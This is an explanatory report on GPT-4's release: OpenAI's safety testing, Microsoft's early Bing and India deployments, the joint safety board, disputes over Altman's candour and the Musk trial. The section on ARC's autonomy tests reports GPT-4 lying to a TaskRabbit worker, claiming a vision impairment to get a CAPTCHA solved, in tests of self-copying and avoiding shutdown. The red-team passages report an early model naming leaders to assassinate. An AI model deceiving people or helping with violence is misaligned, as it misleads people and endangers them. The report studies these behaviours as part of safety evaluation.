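One reason OpenAI gave for taking so long to release GPT-4 was "acceleration risk", the danger that competition between AI companies would lower safety standards. It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how changes to the launch would affect that danger. They predicted that a further six months' delay and quieter publicity would each reduce it, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later complained to The New York Times about the Indian test, is one of four people credited with the forecasting. The forecast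 concerned only OpenAI's launch, and by March Microsoft had already used GPT-4 to start a race with Google.

OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. It had already tested several similar versions, which makes the late date less concerning. Still, OpenAI had time to postpone the launch if the tests found a problem, but little time for retraining.

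### The tests of autonomous abilities

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could, without human help, gather resources, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then put the program on a rented server, gave it a little money and access to a language model, and tested whether it could earn more and set up further copies.

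The individual tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server. In the best-known example, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in writing, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

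ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the overall goal, but it could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that the final version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems, and that weaknesses in both areas had held back the earlier ones. ARC would therefore need to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement". OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for that test. The decision was defensible, since the early results were poor and a modest improvement was unlikely to enable the model to survive on its own. But the tests supported only OpenAI's conclusion that the model "probably" could not do so.

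OpenAI did not say when ARC did its work, so it is unclear whether the results existed when Bing launched. Bing Chat could not run code or spend money, which made this risk smaller there.

Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that red-team testing had to go further. Soon after the release, OpenAI introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT book and order things through other companies' services. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher also on the red team, warned in the Financial Times (2023) that humans could end up "out of the loop". Tests of a model on its own reveal little about what happens after a company connects it to other systems, as Microsoft had already done.

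### Nathan Labenz and the director

Nathan Labenz, who took part in the testing, described it in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay he published in November 2023, days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI. According to his interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Waymark received GPT-4 in August 2022 through a customer preview because it had given good feedback. He then asked to join the red team, and OpenAI thanked him by name in the system card.

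He spent two months on the work, 80 hours a week. By his account, there were about 30 participants, only half of them were engaged, and OpenAI gave them little direction. The company's figure of more than 50 experts presumably covers a longer period.

The first version that Labenz used tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but this one still did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, because he thought the benefits would far outweigh the harm. He was more worried about its successors. When he asked whether OpenAI had set conditions that the model must meet before release, staff replied that they couldn't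 tell him. They may simply have been unwilling to discuss the DSB with an outsider.

Labenz then approached an OpenAI director, whom he did not name. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but she had not used it. She told him she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Another tester told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside it. The director wrote to him that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would take the matter up internally.

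This account rests on Labenz's memory, a year later, of a conversation with one director, who may well have tried the model before March. But Labenz had reasons to keep quiet, since his company depended on OpenAI's models, and his essay also praises OpenAI at length. He thought the director should have asked to use GPT-4, and that Altman may have failed to make clear that it demanded her attention. 80,000 Hours cautioned that nearly everyone involved in Altman's dismissal denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused it. The story is therefore weaker evidence about the dismissal than about the autumn of 2022, when a customer in the advertising business knew GPT-4 far better than at least one of the directors who could have told OpenAI not to release it.

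### The gains OpenAI reported

After GPT-4's initial training, OpenAI refined it mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, as it had with ChatGPT. It added a second signal, for refusals, to people's rankings of replies. A copy of GPT-4 read each reply alongside a written set of rules and sorted it into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a reply with forbidden content. The training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, and also for answering requests known to be harmless so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

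To reduce factual errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to train the reward model, which scores replies during training. It also had GPT-4 list the invented claims in its own replies, rewrite each reply without them, and check again, up to five times. OpenAI then used the original and corrected replies as a training pair.

OpenAI reported these results:

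| Measure | GPT-4 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Producing toxic text when completing sentences from the web | 0.73% of the time | 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
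| Avoiding claims that are missing from a supplied text | 29 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| TruthfulQA, a public test of common falsehoods | About 60% | About 30% for "an earlier version" |

Percentages of this kind hide the starting point. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, put the gain in accuracy at 40%. If that describes the same test as the 19 percentage points, the older model's score was about

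19 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 48

so GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%. OpenAI had designed the questions to be difficult, so ordinary users would have seen fewer errors than that. But GPT-4 still got about a third of them wrong.

Nearly all the baselines in the table are GPT-3.5, so it compares two generations of model and does not isolate what seven months of work added to GPT-4. Comparisons of GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback come closer to that. On multiple-choice exam questions, it did equally well on average before and after. On TruthfulQA, it was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before that training and much better after it. A company that took an early copy would therefore have had most of the model's ability but less of its reliability.

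### Microsoft's confirmation

On the afternoon of the release, Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft confirmed in a blog post that Bing was running on GPT-4, which GeekWire said people had "largely assumed." Neowin (2023) reported that Microsoft had until then referred only to Prometheus and a next-generation OpenAI model. It also quoted Mehdi's message on Twitter that Microsoft had "customized" GPT-4 for search. Two Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and the cloud chief Scott Guthrie, appeared in OpenAI's launch video, so the companies had evidently coordinated their announcements.

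The confirmation was good publicity for Bing, which could now say it had been running the industry's most talked-about model for five weeks. It also meant that users' February conversations with Bing had involved GPT-4. Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model* said "little did we know" that Bing had used the new model all that time.

### Two calendars

| Date | OpenAI's preparation of GPT-4 | Public use through Microsoft |
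|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Training ends and outside testing begins | None reported |
| Late 2022 | Testing and retraining continue; ChatGPT launches with GPT-3.5 | Test in India |
| 7 February 2023 | Testing and retraining continue | Bing preview opens |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI attacks the launch version in internal tests | Preview continues, with ten turns per chat |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with its system card | Microsoft confirms which model Bing uses |

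OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes before launching GPT-4. It also wrote that it had been working on the model and its launch plan since early August. Six months from then ends in early February, about when Bing launched. Counting back from the release on 14 March, the six months begin in mid-September and include the whole 35-day Bing preview. The Indian test falls within the period on either count. OpenAI was still testing on 10 March, so the preview overlapped with its preparations whichever six months it meant.

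Altman told the Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had tested and improved GPT-4 for over six months before "making it publicly available". This is true of the version OpenAI released, but a senator could easily have taken it to mean that no member of the public had used GPT-4 during those months. Some had, through Bing and in India. Altman did not mention Bing, but he was not hiding it, since Microsoft had already publicly confirmed that Bing used GPT-4. The use in India was not yet publicly known.

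### What Bing's users did without

Early users of Bing Chat could read Microsoft's description of its safeguards, but not the underlying model's name, its test scores, or the outside experts' findings. A month after Bing argued with a user about what year it was, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 tends "to double-down on incorrect information."

They probably also lacked some of OpenAI's fine-tuning. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that the company had spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use. Microsoft called Bing's model "an early version" but did not say how early. If the fine-tuning continued until GPT-4's release, a copy that Microsoft took in early February would have missed about the last month of it, and a copy from the summer of 2022 would have missed nearly all of it.

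In the system card, OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, with GPT-4-launch, which had the later safeguards. Bing may have used either of these, an intermediate version, or one that Microsoft had tuned itself. The reported gains and the worst examples from GPT-4-early therefore cannot be applied to Bing in February. Microsoft also did not announce whether or when it replaced Bing's model with the finished one after 14 March.

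In Labenz's account, the early model he tested was so obliging that it would help with a murder if asked, whereas Sydney quarrelled with people who had asked about a film. He was looking mainly for misuse and may not have provoked the model into quarrelling. But if early GPT-4 was normally this eager to please, something Microsoft added, such as its own fine-tuning or hidden instructions, probably produced much of Sydney's hostility. That fits the theory that Microsoft tuned its copy in a hurry.

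OpenAI's version of GPT-4 did not have web search. Without it, the model had little information about events after September 2021, so Bing was better for current news.

### Public use as a safety method

Microsoft and OpenAI both responded to the charge that Bing went out too early by arguing that limited public use is part of making a model safe. Altman told the senators that a company cannot anticipate every use, abuse or failure, and that learning from real people is "vital" to safer systems. He said OpenAI released models gradually to larger groups, with substantial safeguards, and improved them as it learned.

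ChatGPT is a good example of the method working. OpenAI launched it with the weaker GPT-3.5, and users flagged false answers, which became training data for GPT-4. Labenz was worried when he left the red team, but he became more confident when he saw OpenAI testing its safety training on a weaker model first. He found ChatGPT's safeguards far more effective than the ones he had tested, although users got around them on the first day.

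With Bing, Microsoft gave the public GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished its safety work, and the users' conversations went to Microsoft. Bing could count as part of GPT-4's safety testing only if something from those conversations reached OpenAI and changed the model.

OpenAI's March documents contain no sign that this happened. In describing its fixes, OpenAI named ChatGPT as a source of data and mentioned its own production traffic, but it did not attribute any of them to Bing. It cited Bing's website as an example of language models in web browsing, and thanked the Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". Its list of twelve kinds of risk includes harassing content, but as something people obtained by deliberately probing the model. It did not describe a chatbot that becomes hostile to a user who has asked an ordinary question, although newspapers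 had reported this a month earlier.

There are innocent explanations. Five weeks is a short time to collect conversations, label them and retrain a model. Microsoft may not have been free to share what users wrote, and the thanks to the Bing team may refer to lessons that the companies preferred not to publish. Microsoft certainly learned something, since it discovered the trouble with long chats and limited them. But in the post confirming that Bing used GPT-4, Mehdi described the benefits as going from OpenAI to Bing, which would gain as OpenAI improved the model.

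In the documents, OpenAI described its experts, evaluations and training in detail but did not mention a DSB decision on its own release or Microsoft's. DSB approval would have made the method controlled. OpenAI stated seven months later that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4.

Another objection would apply even if the lessons had reached OpenAI. A commenter replying to Lizka's Effective Altruism Forum post about the release argued that OpenAI was running a huge behavioural experiment on more than 100 million people without the formal oversight that protects human research subjects. Companies routinely test products on customers without such oversight, but the objection is stronger for the Indian test, whose users may not have volunteered.

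## What OpenAI's directors were told about safety approvals

OpenAI's board of directors could dismiss Altman, but the published descriptions of the DSB gave the directors no role in its decisions. They therefore depended on OpenAI's staff, especially Altman, to tell them what the DSB had approved. In late 2022, Altman was one of nine directors, who also included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

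Three incidents between then and November 2023 concern what Altman said, or failed to say, about the DSB. Most of what is known about them comes from Keach Hagey's 2025 extract in The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker's 2026 investigation. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, also gave sworn testimony about the third.

### The December 2022 meeting

By December 2022 the directors already had a complaint about Altman. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and Toner later said that they learned of it from Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Zilis works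 for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but Toner's account agrees with hers. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which was apparently below the DSB's threshold, so the complaint was that Altman had not told the directors about the launch, not that an approval was missing.

At the December meeting Altman reportedly told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes as "somewhat controversial". Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the DSB had approved only one.

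If this is accurate, the DSB made separate decisions on three additions to one model. That supports the broader reading of its published mandate, under which approving GPT-4 would not have covered everything OpenAI later did with it. It would also mean the DSB kept records clear enough for a director to compare with what Altman had said.

The DSB may have rejected the other two enhancements, or it may not have reviewed them yet. The misstatement would be more serious if the DSB had rejected them, because the chief executive would have been hiding a refusal. If approval was still pending, he may only have been careless or overconfident. GPT-4 was still three months from release, so the DSB had time to approve the other two before OpenAI offered them to anyone.

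Toner treated the episode as more than a slip. In May 2024 she accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post. The DSB's papers would show what it had approved, but not what Altman believed when he spoke.

### McCauley and "the breach"

McCauley learned of the India test when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of "ChatGPT" there before completing a required safety review. Other accounts say the model was GPT-4, which is more likely because the DSB reviewed models above a threshold.

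This was apparently the same December meeting. If so, at least one director knew about two months before the Bing launch that Microsoft had gone around the DSB. The directors had no authority over Microsoft, but they could have told Altman to raise the matter with the company before it released GPT-4 to Americans. No published account describes them doing so. McCauley had heard only a passing remark and may have needed time to find out what it meant.

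Microsoft could argue that a limited trial was not a deployment and so fell outside the rule. The OpenAI employee who called the test a breach evidently thought the rule covered it, but may not have known the exact terms of the agreement.

The timing also affects how to read Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that the DSB learned of the Indian tests through reports of strange behaviour by Bing. If OpenAI staff already had a name for the episode in December, the company knew of it before the American newspaper stories of February. Either the DSB's members were among the last at OpenAI to learn of the tests, or the reports Kokotajlo meant were the complaints from India.

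It is less clear how much Altman was to blame. In *OpenAI #12*, a 2025 commentary on Hagey's extract, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. A year later, Mowshowitz wrote that someone at Microsoft had tested the model and Altman had neglected to inform the board. The evidence supports the later version, in which Altman was responsible only for keeping quiet about the breach and not for taking part in it. That version requires Altman to have known about the test by the time of the meeting, which is likely if an ordinary employee knew, though nobody has shown it.

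Jacob Hilton's remark that it was "kind of completely ignored" comes directly after the sentence about the missing review, so he more likely meant the review than the incident as a whole. His comment is evidence of how the matter looked to OpenAI's staff, not of what the DSB or Altman did in private. Mowshowitz's long extracts from the article include Altman's replies to several other allegations, often that he did not remember the event, but no reply about India.

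### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal advice

According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, announced on 6 November 2023, did not have to go through the DSB. The company's head lawyer denied having said so. Harrison Dupré reported that when lawyers asked Murati in her deposition for the Musk trial whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

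The published rule did not make clear whether the successor to a model the DSB had already reviewed needed its own review, so the lawyers had a real question to answer. Mowshowitz, who is harshly critical of Altman, thought skipping the DSB in this case was "not crazy".

If Altman had offered that opinion as his own, Murati could have argued with him or asked the DSB whether it agreed. Legal advice is harder to argue with, especially about an agreement with another company, and executives usually act on it. If the advice did not exist, Altman had removed Murati's main reason to check by telling her something false.

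Murati's testimony and the lawyer's denial make this the best supported of the three incidents. The lawyer worked under Altman and had no obvious reason to contradict him unless the statement was false. A misunderstanding is still possible, since the lawyer might have casually remarked that a review was probably unnecessary and later honestly denied giving that advice. Murati's "no" was her judgement of Altman's honesty, and she was not present at any conversation he had with the lawyer.

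Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported. The false statement to Murati would not prove that the model was released without a review, because she could still have sent it to the DSB once she knew what OpenAI's lawyer had really said.

### OpenAI's and Altman's replies

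The weekend after OpenAI's directors removed Altman, the company told employees that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with its safety practices, according to Fortune (2023).

After Altman's return, the new directors had the law firm WilmerHale review his dismissal. According to the summary published in March 2024, the dismissal was not caused by concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary blamed a "loss of trust" without explaining what had caused that loss. Fortune (2024) also reported that OpenAI repeated the review's finding in May 2024, when Toner made her accusations on a podcast, and that the company was "disappointed" she kept returning to the subject. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry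 Summers, made the same argument in The Economist, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

Toner largely agrees with them about the motive. In December 2023 she told The Wall Street Journal that Altman's dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). On the podcast, she complained that he had made the board's job very difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases lying outright (Fortune, 2024).

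OpenAI's reply does not answer her, because a director can believe that GPT-4 was safe enough to release and still object to being told that the DSB had approved something it had not. The law firm listed statements to investors, customers and business partners among the things that did not cause the dismissal. It did not list statements to the directors, which are the subject of all of Toner's and McCauley's main complaints. None of these replies denies any of the three incidents.

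The law firm's review would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the reasoning behind it. By Mowshowitz's account, The New Yorker reported that the review looked at narrow claims of possible criminal conduct, and OpenAI never released a report. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Some board members told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

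Altman disputed some of the stories in The New Yorker and did not recall others. In a call after his dismissal, he reportedly told the directors, "I can't change my personality". Ronan Farrow, one of the article's two reporters, spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that Altman had not pretended the problem didn't exist and had described himself as a people pleaser who had changed over time. Farrow thought him less calculating than his fiercest critics do. That would fit the three incidents fairly well, because in each one the inaccurate or missing information spared Altman an awkward conversation.

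### What weighed in the dismissal

The directors had many other complaints, several of which had no connection with the DSB. Mowshowitz lists these from Hagey's extract:

| Complaint against Altman | Who was affected |
|---|---|
| He launched ChatGPT without telling the directors beforehand | The whole board |
| He did not tell them that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary and for tax reasons | The whole board |
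| He promised two researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, that each could direct the company's research | Both men, and the projects they delayed |
| After Murati complained about how he managed her, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not take her criticism to the directors | Murati |
| He told Sutskever, who was also a director, that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner |

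Hagey called the last of these the most egregious, and Mowshowitz thought it was enough on its own to justify dismissal. It was also recent, since it followed an article Toner wrote in 2023. The two complaints from December 2022 were almost a year old by then, and the directors had not dismissed Altman over them.

The complaints about the DSB could have mattered to Toner and McCauley for a year before they had the votes to act on them, so the complaints' age is weaker evidence that they were unimportant than it seems. Mowshowitz counted five of the nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever, so Toner and McCauley could not have won a vote in December 2022. During 2023 three of Altman's allies left and nobody replaced them. Four of the remaining six directors voted to dismiss him: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora.

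Sutskever probably mattered more than any single complaint, because the other three could not have reached a majority without him. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He collected some seventy pages of Slack messages and other material for the directors, much of it from Murati. GPT-4 Turbo was one of dozens of examples, some as minor as a dispute over who should appear on a live stream. Sutskever still tied the pattern to safety, writing that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI."

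The case against Altman therefore depended on accumulation, and the New Yorker reporters stressed that they had found no smoking gun. Some simple arithmetic shows how an argument of this type works. Suppose that a director starts out thinking there is one chance in five that the chief executive habitually misleads people, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each incident is twice as likely if he does as it would be if he were merely careless. After three independent incidents the odds are

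(1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2

or 2 to 1 that he misleads people, although no single incident would have convinced anyone. The figures are invented, and the weak point is the word "independent". Sutskever was looking for examples, and he took many of them from one colleague who had her own quarrel with Altman. Almost any executive's messages would yield some contradictions to a person who searched them for a year. The December 2022 incident is less open to this objection, because Toner checked one statement against one set of documents, and she did it long before Sutskever compiled his file.

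Toner said in an interview that other executives had also complained, using the phrase "psychological abuse" and sending the directors screenshots (ITPro, *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*). She added that the executives had since tried to play down what they said.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them, and the DSB incidents were part of their evidence. They did not dismiss him because of an unapproved test in India or because GPT-4 was dangerous. The incidents mattered more than a dispute about a live stream because the directors had few other ways to learn what the DSB had decided. Without accurate reports from Altman, they could hardly use their power to overrule a release.

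The directors explained almost none of this when they dismissed Altman, writing only that he had not been consistently candid. Mowshowitz thinks they kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. They did not explain their reasons even to her when they asked her to serve as interim chief executive. She soon turned against them, most of the staff backed Altman, and he returned within days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

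### The depositions in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. The trial opened in April 2026, and his lawyers used the testimony of former directors and executives chiefly to attack Altman's honesty.

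The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May. Besides her answer about GPT-4 Turbo, she said that Altman was "creating chaos", set executives against one another, and told different people opposite things, Khaleej Times reported. Bloomberg Government attributed the chaos to Musk. The Khaleej Times version is more plausible because it quotes her directly on Altman and the remark fits the rest of her complaint.

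Her testimony that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive helped OpenAI most. In November 2023 she pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully and feared that the company would fall apart. A jury could reasonably conclude that she did not think his conduct over GPT-4 Turbo disqualified him. But her preference has no bearing on whether the lawyer gave the advice, and she could have thought Altman untruthful and still considered his sudden removal worse. By 2026 she ran a competing AI company, which gave her some reason to speak badly of OpenAI.

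McCauley's testimony, which the jury heard in video extracts on 7 May, was broader. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and senior colleagues' complaints about him. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She seemed nervous and sometimes halting, which may have hurt her with the jury, though it is poor evidence that she was wrong about events several years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors also heard from Toner about the decision to dismiss Altman.

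Musk's side tried to build a legal argument from these accounts through David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had lied about whether one was necessary. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. Rosie Campbell had made a similar point about precedent in her testimony on India.

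In cross-examination, a lawyer for Microsoft tried to discount Schizer's opinion on the grounds that he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to judge a nonprofit board's duties, which is right as far as the safety review goes. The larger weakness was that his opinion depended on facts Molo still had to prove, so it added nothing to the evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped the DSB.

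Altman testified on 12 May. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that he said Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself, at one point through a merger with Tesla. Musk's lawyers challenged Altman's credibility in cross-examination, using statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner and criticism from earlier in his career. This was the closest the trial came to directly testing Altman's word against what those three had said.

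### A verdict about time limits

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to decide whom to believe. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

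Jurors first had to decide whether each claim had been brought too late. If it had, the verdict form instructed them to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or enriched itself unjustly, as Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. They found both claims too late. This was not a finding that OpenAI had acted lawfully, as the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* notes. OpenAI's lead lawyer nonetheless claimed that the verdict exposed the suit as a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality".

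The verdict had little to do with the DSB. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. The cut-offs for his three counts fell in August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors decided that any harm to him had come before those dates. The December 2022 meeting, McCauley's conversation about India and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo all came afterwards. They could have affected the jury's view of Altman's character, but the alleged injury was OpenAI's change into a for-profit business, which had begun years before GPT-4 existed.

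Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled the questions about the DSB, because no claim required the court to decide whether Microsoft needed approval for the India test or whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Jurors could have found for Musk on financial grounds alone, or for OpenAI while believing all of Murati's testimony.

On 19 May Musk asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. When the Mondaq commentary appeared later that summer, she had not granted it and he had not formally appealed. News that xAI had gone to the appeals court was about a different lawsuit, over data centre trade secrets. The claims still open in the main case are mostly about competition, including Microsoft's exclusive licence and its supply of computing to OpenAI. In July the judge appointed a mediator to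 try to settle the entire dispute in confidential talks.

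## Rules for releasing another company's model since 2023

The court in Musk's lawsuit did not have to decide whether Microsoft needed approval for the India test, so the trial set no rule for later releases. By then, Microsoft and OpenAI had a different contract, Microsoft had written its own safety framework, and several governments had begun to regulate the most capable models. A company that releases another company's model today faces many more written rules than Microsoft did in 2022, but few of them give either company a say over the other's launch.

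### Whether the DSB still operates

Microsoft described the DSB in the present tense in October 2023 and expected the board's process to change. OpenAI's public summaries of the October 2025 and April 2026 contract changes do not mention the DSB, and neither does the safety framework that Microsoft revised in February 2026. These omissions are weak evidence that the DSB has closed, because the contract summaries are only a few hundred words long and could easily leave out a joint committee.

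OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the model runs in a sealed test environment. In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available "to people and organizations more broadly". A model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI wrote that its own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and its own Safety and Security Committee may oversee them.

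The Safety and Security Committee looks like the strongest of these checks, but it would not have covered the India test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate structure, wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions and halt a release. The group quotes the committee's remit as covering OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates". Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but OpenAI does not control Microsoft, so the committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a model but could not stop Microsoft from running a copy it already had.

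The DSB's 2023 rule, which covered deployments by either company, would also be awkward to apply now. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud company, which cleared the way for its models to run on Amazon Bedrock, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Bedrock competes with Microsoft's Azure, so under the old rule Microsoft's members of the DSB would be voting on whether OpenAI could supply a rival.

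OpenAI's members would have the same conflict. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reported that Microsoft unveiled seven models of its own in 2026, including MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft says it trained without help from OpenAI's models. Under the 2023 wording, any of these models above the threshold would need approval from a board that includes a direct competitor. The companies could have narrowed the rule to OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products, or let it lapse. Either change would be understandable, and they could have made it without an announcement.

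### Safety in the new contracts

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft held about 27% of it. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is the only mention of safety in the terms OpenAI listed, and it covers only models developed after AGI, so the published terms put no safety condition on the models Microsoft uses now. OpenAI did not define the guardrails or say who would judge whether they were appropriate.

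The agreement also gives Microsoft rights to some unreleased OpenAI models, including those intended only for research or for OpenAI's own staff. The companies class these models as research IP, along with the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems. Microsoft keeps its research IP rights until an expert panel confirms AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. It has separate rights to model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning models. In late 2022, GPT-4 was similarly a working model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft may show an unreleased model to the public.

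The 2025 terms leave one decision to outsiders. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts has to verify the claim. The companies needed the panel because a lot of money depended on the answer, since verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue sharing. The panel judges how capable a system is, not whether anyone should release it.

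In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, and the two companies told customers in a joint statement (Microsoft, 2026) that their agreement had not changed. They amended it in April. None of the points in OpenAI's (2026) summary of the new terms concerns a safety review. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need, but OpenAI can also sell them on any other cloud.

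The amendment weakened what had in effect been a Microsoft veto, though neither company had called it one. Until April, developers who wanted to build OpenAI's models into their own software could mostly reach them only through Azure. If Microsoft had refused to host a model on safety grounds, OpenAI would have struggled to sell it to those customers, although it could still have used the model in ChatGPT. Now a refusal by Microsoft would only keep the model off Azure.

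The promise to put products on Azure first may also recreate the conditions of 2022, because Microsoft will often have to work with unreleased OpenAI models to prepare them for customers. The companies have not made public the contract terms that determine whether Microsoft may test those models on the public before OpenAI releases them.

### How Microsoft treats models it did not train

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) after it and fifteen other companies made voluntary safety commitments in May 2024. Staff first test a model on hard benchmarks in subjects such as reasoning, science and software engineering. If the results show frontier-level ability, staff examine whether the model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it could work on its own at an expert level. They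 rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may release a model only if every rating is medium or below with safeguards in place. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

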